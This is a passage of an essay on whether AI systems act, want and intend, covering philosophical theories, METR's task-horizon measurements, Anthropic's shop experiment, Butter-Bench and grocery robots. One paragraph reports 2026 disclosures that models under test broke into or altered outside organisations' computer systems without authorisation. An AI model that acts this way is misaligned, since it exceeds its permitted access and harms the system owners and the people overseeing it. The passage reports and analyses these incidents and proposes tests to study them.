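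His scale for efficacy is less convincing. A system has no efficacy if a person is "in the loop", meaning that the system only presents information and the person acts on it. It has low efficacy if it controls something, physical or virtual, while a person "on the loop" supervises and corrects it. High efficacy requires acting on the physical world with no help or monitoring. A robot vacuum cleaner alone in a flat could therefore score higher than software that can empty its owner's bank account. The amount of human control is worth measuring, but separately from how large the system's effect is and whether it is physical.

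### Whether the system wants anything

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that systems built like the Smallville characters have beliefs and desires on most theories of what those states are. They begin with theories that look only at what a system tends to do, such as Robert Stalnaker's. He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character that planned the party appears to meet this standard. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett should agree, because little besides the goal of a party connects all the character's conversations.

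Representationalists think beliefs and desires are internal states that have content and help cause a system's behaviour, so behaviour alone is not enough. Jerry Fodor added that these states must work roughly as everyday psychology predicts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in a Smallville character's file easily meet these conditions. "You want to plan a party", for example, has a meaning, and deleting it would change what the character does. Fodor believed that people think in an internal language of thought, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that for these systems, that language is English.

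Some theories give reason to doubt that language models have beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in a tendency to have certain conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. According to the hedonic theory of desire, wanting milk is being disposed to feel pleasure when you seem to have it, so a system without feelings would have no desires. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by the roles that scientists find they play in human minds, and a language model may work too differently to have states with those roles. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply to the first two theories that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

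The argument is strongest for the theories with the weakest requirements. The representationalist part relies on the file being in English, but a note on a fridge is also in English, and it has a meaning because people can read it. Whether the sentence means anything to the system, which is the question Harnad asked about the dictionary, depends on the network that reads the file. Park and colleagues also wrote the wish for a party into the character's description, so the experiment is evidence that a system can act on a goal someone has given it, as a grocery model does with "get milk, eggs and coffee".

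A model's answers can also change with the wording of the prompt. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift one model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. A system that unstable hardly has the settled dispositions that Stalnaker's and Dennett's theories both require.

Some changes of this kind are harmless. If a model buys oat milk for one household and cow's milk for another because their prompts describe different tastes, it is responding to information, as a human assistant would. A fair test would change only details that ought to make no difference. People are also sensitive to wording, and are more willing to accept an operation when told the survival rate than when told the death rate. The model in Sclar and colleagues' most extreme result was small and is now old, and the highly capable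 models that Smolin and Wilder tested were consistent enough for one answer to predict others fairly well. Storing the request also makes the system more consistent, because the program puts the same words back into the input at every step. The objection is therefore stronger against the network alone than against the network together with its records.

### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds raised another doubt in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, and give the example of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has normally chosen an object. But if a user asks the chatbot to reveal its object, then reruns that step, it may name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well. It said it had thought of something because a player would say so at that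 point in the game. A chatbot might say "I'd like to find you the best eggs" for the same sort of reason.

A model that had to write the object in a file at the start of the game could name the same one every time, but that wouldn't show that it had stopped playing a character. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a novelist who works out in detail what each of her characters would do, given their beliefs and desires. The characters don't really believe or want anything. Neither does a marionette, however lifelike, because what the puppeteer thinks about each movement explains that movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system has beliefs and desires of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to somebody else's thoughts about that behaviour.

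This test raises a problem for the role-play objection. The objection compares the character to a marionette, which fits only if the network has thoughts about what the character should do next. But if the network has such thoughts, the system contains a thinker. The test also gives different results for different parts of an Instacart order. The software probably put a particular brand of flour in the basket without anyone thinking about that brand, but the payment went through because the user looked at the basket and approved it.

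Role play is a good reason to distrust a model's statements about its wishes, but a much weaker reason to deny that the model placed an order. An actor who buys milk with real money while in character has still bought milk. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that someone who sends money because a chatbot tricked them gets no comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

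### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks we can attribute agency to language models without assuming that they understand anything. In 2023 he claimed that they have "liberated agency from intelligence". Van Lier quotes and disputes this phrase in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. ChatGPT produces a useful text only when a person chooses the prompt, checks the result and knows what to correct. Van Lier concludes that the agent is the person and the model together, with the person in charge, and that this agent has plenty of intelligence.

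The view that only the user and the model together can act fits the Instacart order well, since the user makes the request and approves the basket. It fits less well when a model works for hours and uses error messages to correct its mistakes. A person still sets the task, but employers set tasks too, and we don't usually conclude that only the employer and employee together can act.

Van Lier has a stronger objection to Floridi's definition of an agent. In a joint paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders count anything that starts a change in its surroundings as an agent, and they accept that this makes an earthquake as much an agent as a person. The word "agent" then means no more than "cause". Van Lier would call a thing an agent only if something is "up to" it, and admits that this is hard to judge in machines. In a self-driving laboratory, for example, an AI system proposes hypotheses and controls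 the robots that test them. One could call the system autonomous, because it does what only researchers used to do, or call it high-level automation, because its designers decided in advance how it would do so.

The choice of eggs raises the same problem. The model decides nothing if the shop's app always takes the cheapest box in stock, but it decides rather more if it has to weigh the price against a remark the user once made about caged hens. Floridi's definition counts the model as acting in both cases, but it also counts a power cut that spoils the milk as acting. Floridi could still be right that a system can order groceries successfully without understanding what it is doing. Such a system could even have desires in Stalnaker's undemanding sense.

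### Longer tasks and a small shop

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how well models complete longer tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate to find its time horizon, the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Later measurements gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

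A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that one can leave the model alone for 12 hours. The figure is the time a person would need, and at that length the model fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a model might have about the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. If so, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed with probability *p* on tasks that take a person

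12 × ln *p* / ln 0.5 hours

This gives 3.9 hours for a success rate of 80%, and only about ten minutes for 99%. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that a program can usually score, and other people seldom interfere. These tasks provide good evidence that a model can stick to a given goal and recover from some of its mistakes, but mostly in orderly conditions.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, the model could search the web, keep notes, send emails, change prices and talk to customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves when it asked.

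The model found suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one. After a customer questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but it was giving them again within days. On Bratman's account, an intention should settle a matter for longer than that.

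At one point the model told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This looks much like role play in Shanahan's sense, with the model still playing a shopkeeper after the part had stopped making sense. But the model had also changed real prices and spent real money, and those results didn't depend on whether it was right about what it was.

For a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the company used newer models, improved the tools and added another model as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive helped less. It reduced discounts, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps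 because the two models had such similar training. The shopkeeper was also ready to agree to buy onions in advance at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into or altered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. No person had to carry out these steps for them to have real effects, so the models' efficacy, at least in digital environments, is no longer in much doubt. Intention is harder to establish. A model might have treated an outside system as part of the exercise, or it might have represented the system as somebody else's and continued anyway. On the standard conception, the break-in could be the model's action in both cases, if the model was intentionally trying to complete the test, but only in the second case might it have intentionally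 broken into someone else's system. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could repeat the test with a clear notice that the system belongs to an outside company and see whether the model stops.

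## What would a robot need in order to fetch groceries?

When someone orders through Instacart, a person still walks round the shop, picks up the eggs and takes them to the door. A robot would have to do this itself, along with things that customers hardly think of as work, such as looking in the fridge before ordering and putting the milk away afterwards. The table lists the steps of the errand in order.

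| Step | What the robot needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the request | The household's usual brands, budget, acceptable substitutes and deadline, or a way to ask about them | It buys milk at twice the usual price |
| Check what is at home | The ability to recognise food in a crowded fridge and judge how much is left | It counts an empty carton as milk |
| Plan | A sequence of steps that fits the shop's opening hours and the robot's battery | It arrives after closing time |
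| Travel | A way to track its own position and get through doors and across roads | It meets a kerb that it can't climb |
| Find the item | The ability to tell similar packets apart and to search when the shelves have changed | It takes decaffeinated coffee |
| Grasp it | A grip and a force that suit the object | It knocks over the next carton |
| Pay | A means of payment and permission to use it | It leaves although the card payment failed |
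| Deal with people | The ability to predict where people will walk, give way and answer questions | It blocks the aisle |
| Carry it back | A way to keep the load steady and cold | The coffee crushes the eggs |
| Put it away | The ability to open the fridge and find a free space | It leaves the milk on the counter |
| Check the result | A comparison between what arrived and what the user wanted | It reports success with a broken egg in the box |
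| Stop | A way to tell that the errand is finished or has become impossible | It goes out for milk again |

### In the shop

Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues (2024) at the Toyota Research Institute built a robot to do the middle part of this errand, which they describe in *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild*. Its task was to collect 20 items from a random shopping list, put them in a basket and bring them back to where it started. The list drew on about 1,000 products, and the team tested the robot in an ordinary grocery shop during six week-long visits over 18 months.

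The team first moved cameras through the shop to build a three-dimensional map showing each product's position. The robot uses this map to plan a short route past everything on its list. Its estimate of its position drifts as it drives, so it compares its camera view with the map whenever it reaches an item. It then looks for the coffee by matching the packets on the shelf against product photographs from the internet. If the shop has moved the coffee to another aisle since the team made the map, the robot has to find it some other way.

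Whether the robot can grasp the coffee depends partly on where it stops. *Mobi-π* (2025) found that in a mock grocery shop, a robot using one standard method often stopped too close to its target or at a bad angle, and then failed to pick up the item. Products on a full shelf may also stand too close together for a gripper to fit between them. *In the Wild Ungraspable Object Picking with Bimanual Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2024) describes a robot that made room by repeatedly pushing its gripper into the narrow gap and nudging the neighbouring item aside. It handled groceries weighing up to 3.1 kg.

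A robot may need to change its grip to shelve even a milk carton. In a restocking task from *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), the carton starts in a box where the robot can reach only its top. The robot can't put the carton on the shelf while holding it by the top, so it has to set it down on a table and grip it again from the side. The researchers divide this process into ten movements per carton.

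*RoboBenchMart* (2025) tested four vision-language-action models in a simulated shop, after training them on demonstrations of tasks there. The best one put the right item in the basket in 55% of attempts in familiar surroundings. This fell to 31% when the layout of the shop changed, and to 5% when the layout changed and the items had appeared only in other tasks during training. In a sample of its failures, half came from the grasp and a fifth from going for the wrong product. The researchers used only 248 demonstrations for each combination of task, item and shelf or fridge, and they suggest that the models may need much more training on shops.

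Some shops have made the errand easier for the robot. According to The Zambian Observer's *Chinese Company Deploys Humanoid Robots to Run Convenience Stores*, Galbot has opened more than 20 shops of about nine square metres, each with a single robot. Customers choose their items and pay at a terminal before the robot fetches anything. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robot deployed in convenience store in Beijing* (2026) shows a robot fetching drinks that customers order on a tablet. Because customers select the exact product, the robot doesn't have to work out which milk they want. It also doesn't have to pay or find its way home.

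An ordinary supermarket is harder, partly because of the other customers. Africanews' *Denmark tests humanoid robots in supermarkets to help to ease staff workload* (2026) reports that human operators still guide every movement of the robots learning to restock shelves at a supermarket near Copenhagen. The developers hope the robots will work independently by early 2027, mainly at night. Danish law would have to change before the robots could work independently among shoppers.

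### Knowing when to ask

"Get milk" doesn't specify the kind, the size or the price. The robot would need to judge when to ask, because asking about everything would be a nuisance and never asking would often mean bringing the wrong milk. It can't rely only on a language model's confidence to decide, because such models are sometimes confident and wrong.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, propose checking that confidence against past cases. Their method, KnowNo, uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

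1. The language model that plans for the robot lists up to four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Beforehand, the researchers put the model through a set of practice cases for which they know the right answer. They record how much confidence it gave to that answer each time, and set a threshold that the right answer usually reached.
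4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If one option remains, it goes ahead. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose between them.

Suppose the household wants the right option to be among those the robot keeps at least 85% of the time. With *N* practice cases and an acceptable error rate of ε, one ranks the recorded confidences from highest to lowest and takes the one at position

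(*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For 400 cases and an error rate of 0.15, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the threshold is the 341st highest confidence. Suppose this threshold is 0.20 and the robot has to choose between three kinds of milk.

| What the planner has to go on | Whole | Semi-skimmed | Oat | Not listed | Options at 0.20 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get milk" | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Whole and semi-skimmed, so it asks |
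| "Get milk", and a record of ten orders for semi-skimmed | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Semi-skimmed, so it buys that |

If the household wants 95% instead, the threshold drops to the 381st highest confidence, perhaps 0.08. In the first case, oat milk now stays on the list, and the robot asks about all three. In the second case, it still buys semi-skimmed without asking. So the robot asks more questions when it has to be more reliable, but mainly where the request is unclear.

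The method doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. If a model often assigns low confidence to the right answer, the threshold will be low and the robot will ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two letters regardless of which options they labelled, the plans still met the 85% target, but the system needed help in 86% of cases.

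An errand requires many choices, and earlier ones affect what the robot faces later. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence of steps as one practice case and record the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step in it, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. They tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a version that never asked for help. It asked at least once in 92% of trials, though the researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose.

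The guarantee is an average over cases like the practice ones, so it may not hold if the household's tastes change. Even when it holds, the robot can be wrong without asking. If oat milk is the only option above the threshold and the user wanted whole milk, the robot will buy oat milk. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly, that the planner has an accurate description of the objects around it, and that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. When they tested the method on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

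Some newer systems have to find out what the options are before they can ask about them. The robot in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a map of the furniture but no list of what is on it. If someone asks for snacks from the dining table, it might drive there, see bread and two different doughnuts, and ask which the person would like. A grocery robot could similarly look at the shelf first to avoid asking about a brand that has sold out.

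Mi and colleagues trained the planner on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for making progress on the task and for asking a limited number of questions when similar objects might confuse it. In simulation, reinforcement learning raised its success rate on deliberately vague requests from 36.9% to 56.9%. The best existing model they tested, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on 53.8% without special training. On a physical robot, the system completed 55% of 20 vague requests. It asked 11 questions in total, so it asked none in at least nine of the trials.

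### Why recovery matters more than skill

By the count of ten movements for a carton, taking milk, eggs and coffee off the shelf and later putting them away would come to about 60 steps, even without the travelling. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing repairs a failure, the whole errand succeeds with probability

0.99<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.55

Now suppose the robot notices every failure and can try the step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The errand succeeds with probability

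0.9999<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.994

Without second attempts, the robot could fail at no more than one step in 10,000 if it were to reach this figure. A clumsier robot that recovers from mistakes also does much better than a skilful one that doesn't.

| Success rate of each attempt | Failures that the robot notices and retries once | Success rate of the errand |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 55% |
| 99% | Half | 74% |
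| 99% | All | 99% |
| 95% | None | 5% |
| 95% | All | 86% |

Bajracharya and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers who study how to plan a robot's movements often accept success rates of 90 to 95% while trying to make the movements shorter or the planning faster. At 95%, a robot that needed just one planned movement for each of 20 items would complete the list only 36% of the time.

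The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that the robot notices every failure, that it can repeat any step, and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. All four assumptions can be false in a real shop.

Steps affect one another, as when a robot parks badly and then can't reach the shelf. In *RoboBenchMart*, the best model opened a fridge in 56% of attempts, moved an item to the basket in 55% and closed a fridge in 91%. If these success rates were independent, it would have completed all three steps in a row about 28% of the time, but it never did. It had been trained only on the separate tasks, so each step may have left the robot in a position from which it had not learned to continue.

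Some failures are also easy to miss. A robot can detect a slipping carton by the change in force on its gripper, but it can't feel that it has picked up decaffeinated coffee instead of regular. To catch that mistake, it has to read the label or compare the basket with the request.

If the robot drops an egg, it can't try that step again. If ten of the 60 steps are like this and the robot can retry the rest, the errand succeeds about 90% of the time. Designers can gain more by making those ten steps safer, for example by having the robot carry the eggs separately, than by improving the others.

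A second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. If a jar is too wide for the gripper, closing the gripper again won't work, so the robot should use both arms or ask for help. In *Task Planning for Mobile Manipulation in Retail Stores using Foundation Models*, Vakharia, Garai and colleagues (2026) use language models to revise a restocking robot's plan in response to feedback about errors, although they tested the complete system only in simulation.

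The physical trials by Mi and colleagues suggest that recovering from failed attempts already helps. Basic operations such as picking and placing worked in about 85% of 600 attempts. Moving an object takes at least one pick and one place, so without second attempts the robot should succeed at most about 73% of the time. It completed all 20 of its pick-and-place trials. The two figures may not come from the same attempts, but luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

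### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, the company behind the office shop, has run a controlled comparison of people and language models on a much smaller errand than fetching groceries. Nobody has run one on the whole grocery errand. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models directed a small wheeled robot around an office to deliver butter. The robot had a camera, a map and a charging dock, but no arms, so people put things on its tray. At each turn the model received the latest images and chose one command, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photograph, sending a message or waiting.

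The benchmark has five separate tasks and one that combines them. Six models each attempted every task five times. Three people did the same tasks by operating the robot remotely with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the office in advance.

| Task | What counts as success | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The robot finds the packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
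| Infer | The model picks out the bag most likely to contain butter, which has a label about keeping it cold | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Absence | The model notices that the user has left their desk, and asks or keeps looking | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | The robot stays, or the model says it will stay, until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan | The robot reaches the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
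| Whole delivery | The robot goes to the kitchen, then to the user, then back to its dock within 15 minutes, with confirmation at both stops | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%. With only five attempts at each task, the differences between the leading models mean little, but the gap between them and people is large.

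Several failures came from misjudging when to ask or wait. In one trial, Grok 4 told the user that the butter had arrived, then sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before the user had replied. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model with extra training for robots, asked so many questions that it failed three attempts at the whole delivery. A planner with calibrated confidence might be better at deciding when to ask, but only after it had noticed that something was missing. In 30 attempts at a task where the user had left their desk, no model noticed that the user was gone.

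The scores can also make a model look better or worse than it was. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on the planning task to luck. Models tended to choose points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls, and repeated failures sometimes made the robot drift round the corner. The same model scored zero on the butter bag task. In one attempt it noticed the right bag, and a more careless model would have passed by guessing. It reasonably turned the robot for a better look instead, but lost its bearings and gave up.

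Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised "pass the butter" as a line from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot learns that passing butter is its only purpose. It replied with the robot's lines, which continued the joke well, but it did not deliver the butter.

Repeated attempts can go wrong, as they did during development when the robot's charging dock stopped working. The program around an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, kept instructing it to dock, even after the model had failed twice and recommended that a person check the dock. After more than 20 failures, the model was writing mock therapy notes and a musical about docking. Newer models reacted less dramatically, but a calmer reaction would not have charged the battery. The system needed a rule for when to stop trying and get help.

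Butter-Bench took place in a single office and did not test grasping, paying or travelling outdoors. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, the founders of Andon Labs said they chose a simple robot to test high-level decisions, which several robotics companies also leave to a language model. They gave no newer scores, so it is unclear how much better 2026 models would do.

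## How do today's robots turn words into movement?

Around 1970, the computer scientist Terry Winograd got a simulated robot arm to follow typed instructions in a very small world. His program, SHRDLU, controlled the arm above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. If someone typed "Pick up a big red block" and a green block was on top of it, SHRDLU moved the green block first. If the person then asked why it had moved the green block, it could name the step that required this. Winograd had written the procedures that connected words with blocks and movements, and the program kept an exact list of where everything was. It had no camera, so it could do nothing with a block that wasn't on the list.

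SayCan, Google's robot system from 2022, chose each step from a fixed list of skills. It scored each skill by multiplying a language model's estimate that the skill was useful by a learned estimate that it would succeed, given what the robot could see at the time. Suppose someone asks for a can that is on a counter across the room from the robot. "Pick up the can" is rated 0.5 for usefulness but has only a 0.1 chance of succeeding from that distance, so it scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. "Go to the counter" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot does that first. At the counter, the chance of picking up the can might rise to 0.8, which raises that skill's score to 0.4. Google reported that in a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of instructions and successfully carried out 74% of all instructions.

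### From images and words to movement

SayCan could only choose between skills that engineers had defined in advance. A vision-language-action model has no such list, because it produces the movements itself. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a Google system from 2023. A more recent example is π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe it, the model works in a loop:

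1. The network receives the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds.
2. The larger part of the network, with 4 billion parameters, processes all this. It started out as an ordinary model for images and text, so it had already learned what milk cartons look like from the web.
3. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, produces a chunk of 50 small movements. On most of the company's robots, this is one second of motion.
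4. The robot makes the first 15 or 25 of these movements, and the network produces a new chunk from new images.

The robot can correct its reach two or three times a second. Because the network needs time to calculate, it works on the next chunk of movements while the robot is still carrying out the current one. If the two chunks didn't match, the arm would jerk at the changeover. To prevent this, the program keeps the movements the robot will make during the calculation, and the network fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from them.

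Models turn their calculations into movements in two main ways. The first, used by RT-2, is to produce tokens, as a language model does. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 intervals and gave each interval a token. If the gripper can move up to 10 cm either way along some direction, each interval is about 0.8 mm wide, and a movement of 3 cm falls in the 167th interval. The method needs hardly any change to a language model, but producing one token after another is slow. According to Kadam and Parsa, the largest version of RT-2 produced one to three commands a second.

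π0.7 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them in a few steps towards a sensible movement. During training, a program takes a movement that a person demonstrated, *a*, and a random number, *z*, and picks a point between them:

*x* = (1 − *t*)*z* + *ta*

where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network sees *x* and *t*, along with the images and the instruction, and learns to output the difference *a* − *z*. If the demonstrated movement was 3 cm and the random number was −1, the right output is 4. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to look up. The network starts from a new random number, and in π0.7 it takes five steps, each one fifth of its output. Starting from −1 with an output of 4 each time, the number goes

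−1 → −0.2 → 0.6 → 1.4 → 2.2 → 3

The network does this for every joint and every movement in the chunk at once.

Flow matching's random start is useful because people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reached round the left side of a jar to get to the milk and half went round the right. A network that learned the average would drive the gripper into the jar. With flow matching, some starting numbers lead to the left and others to the right, and both routes reach the milk.

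Most of the training data comes from people operating robots remotely. A program records the images, the joint positions and the operator's commands, and training makes the model more likely to produce the recorded movements in those circumstances. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such recordings for π0, an earlier model. That is roughly five years of full-time work for one operator, so developers also look for data that takes less labor to collect. Kadam and Parsa note that the chip company Nvidia trained a recent version of its GR00T model on 20,000 hours of video that people had filmed from their own point of view.

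### Choosing the next step in words

A chunk of movements lasts about a second, but putting away the shopping takes minutes. Many systems therefore have two levels. The upper level uses the whole instruction and the scene to pick the next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door". The lower level, a vision-language-action model, turns that phrase and the current images into arm movements. Brooks's robots also had layers, but those layers didn't pass sentences to each other.

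A single network can handle both levels. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, writes the subtask and then produces the movements for it. In other designs, the upper level passes on lists of numbers that people can't read instead of words. Using words lets engineers see which subtask the robot was attempting when it failed, and lets a person take over the upper level and say what to do next.

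But verbal instructions leave out details, such as how to grip the handle when told to "open the fridge door", so π0.7 can also use pictures of the next subgoal. A separate network, first trained to generate and edit images, produces pictures of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later if all goes well. It makes new ones whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. The lower level then has to find movements that would make the scene match the picture, so the picture has the same direction of fit as a shopping list.

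In *AdaHVLA*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference an upper level makes. They tested π0.5 on simulated multi-stage tasks, without changing its parameters. By itself, it completed 20.0% of the simpler tasks and 6.7% of longer ones in which later stages depended on earlier ones. They then added a program that used language models to track progress and give π0.5 its instructions. The first version raised the rates only slightly, to 25.0% and 10.0%. Other language models then revised the program after studying attempts at ten practice tasks of each kind. With the revised program, π0.5 completed 55.8% and 38.3% of the test tasks.

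The arm was no more skilful than before, so at least some of its earlier failures must have come from poor instructions. One common mistake is to give the next instruction too soon. Tang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has reached a doorway but not yet gone through it.

### Remembering what has happened

The current camera image often doesn't show which step comes next. A carton on the counter looks the same whether the robot has just brought it home or just taken it out of the fridge to pour a glass. Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, saw this problem when they had π0.5 try to turn on a radio in a simulated living room. After picking up the radio, the model moved on to putting it down without pressing the button.

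An added upper level writes a short memory and the next subtask at each step. For a grocery robot, the memory might be "I took the milk off the shelf" and the subtask "put the milk in the basket". The memory is a record, like the detective's notebook in Anscombe's example, and the subtask is like the shopper's list. If the carton has slipped out of the gripper, the system should correct the memory, but it should still carry out the subtask by picking up the carton again. When a physical robot failed to grasp an object, the upper level recorded that the object wasn't secured, then sent the lower level a command to open the gripper and try again, although nobody had written a separate program for recovering from failed grasps.

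The memory raised the average success rate across the stages of the radio task from 30% to 40%, and from 42% to 64% in a simulated package-sorting task. A memory can record that the radio's button still needs pressing, but it can't help the gripper hit the button. The robot pressed it in only 10% of attempts with the memory and never without it.

Storing more images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *MOST* (2026) tested three simulated household jobs, such as preparing breakfast, with demonstrations averaging 3.8 minutes. A leading model with no memory completed none of them in 90 attempts, and neither did a version that kept a compressed history of what its cameras had seen. A third version learned to use its history to track which stage it had reached and what state each object was in. It completed only 6.7% of attempts, but on average it got about twice as far through the jobs as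 the model without a memory.

Robots also need to remember where things are. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action*, point out that most vision-language-action models assume the object is in view, and may get stuck if it isn't. Their robot turns its head to scan the room, stores the appearance and position of each object, and updates the record as it works. In one task it took 32 seconds on average to grasp an object that had been out of view, while a robot without this memory took 58. A grocery robot would need the same kind of memory to go back for eggs it had passed on the way to the milk.

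### What the main systems can do

Google DeepMind announced its current robot model in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. It has two levels: a planner that studies the instruction and camera video, and a separate model that moves the robot. The company evaluated it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*). According to the company, success rates were 30–100% higher than with the previous version, and the robot worked 20–30% faster.

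How good a 30–100% improvement is depends on the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives DeepMind's results for a humanoid robot, which picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The improvement would raise that 36% to between 47% and 72%. At 76.3% per item, with one attempt at each, a robot would get all three of milk, eggs and coffee off a shelf about 44% of the time.

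The highest figure for the new model is a 96% success rate in Mercedes-Benz factories, where, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, humanoid robots autonomously took car parts from shared containers and laid them out in the order the assembly line needed. This was repetitive work in places set up for it. Parada told reporters that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. According to Infobae's *Google presenta una IA para que robots humanoides aprendan a dominar todo* (2026), the July planner could direct a robot for several minutes and make hundreds of decisions. It was much less good at judging a task's progress. Given five bands, from just begun to nearly finished, it chose the correct one 57.4% of the time.

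π0.7 is from April 2026. Its main novelty is that the training examples include information about how well each attempt went. A label might give the task as "peel vegetables", the subtask as "pick up the peeler", the speed, a quality score out of five, and whether the robot made a mistake. This lets the network learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because engineers always ask the finished model for a score of five and no mistakes.

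Some of the recordings π0.7 learned from came from earlier models that had learned by reward to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes, and π0.7 matched those specialists. This is close to the case that troubled Butlin's theory, in which one robot learns from reward and a second learns to copy it. But π0.7 also learned from scores that depended on results, so it didn't learn only by copying. Butlin's test wouldn't give a clear result for it.

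Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates are often above 90% on tasks it had trained on, and between 60 and 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In one test, the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though it had no examples of those arms folding. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten very experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time.

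Longer unfamiliar tasks required human help. Ai and colleagues say that simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work. A person had to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer", which could take up to five minutes. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it. The researchers then trained an upper level on the coaching instructions, and the robot could do such tasks alone about as well as with a coach.

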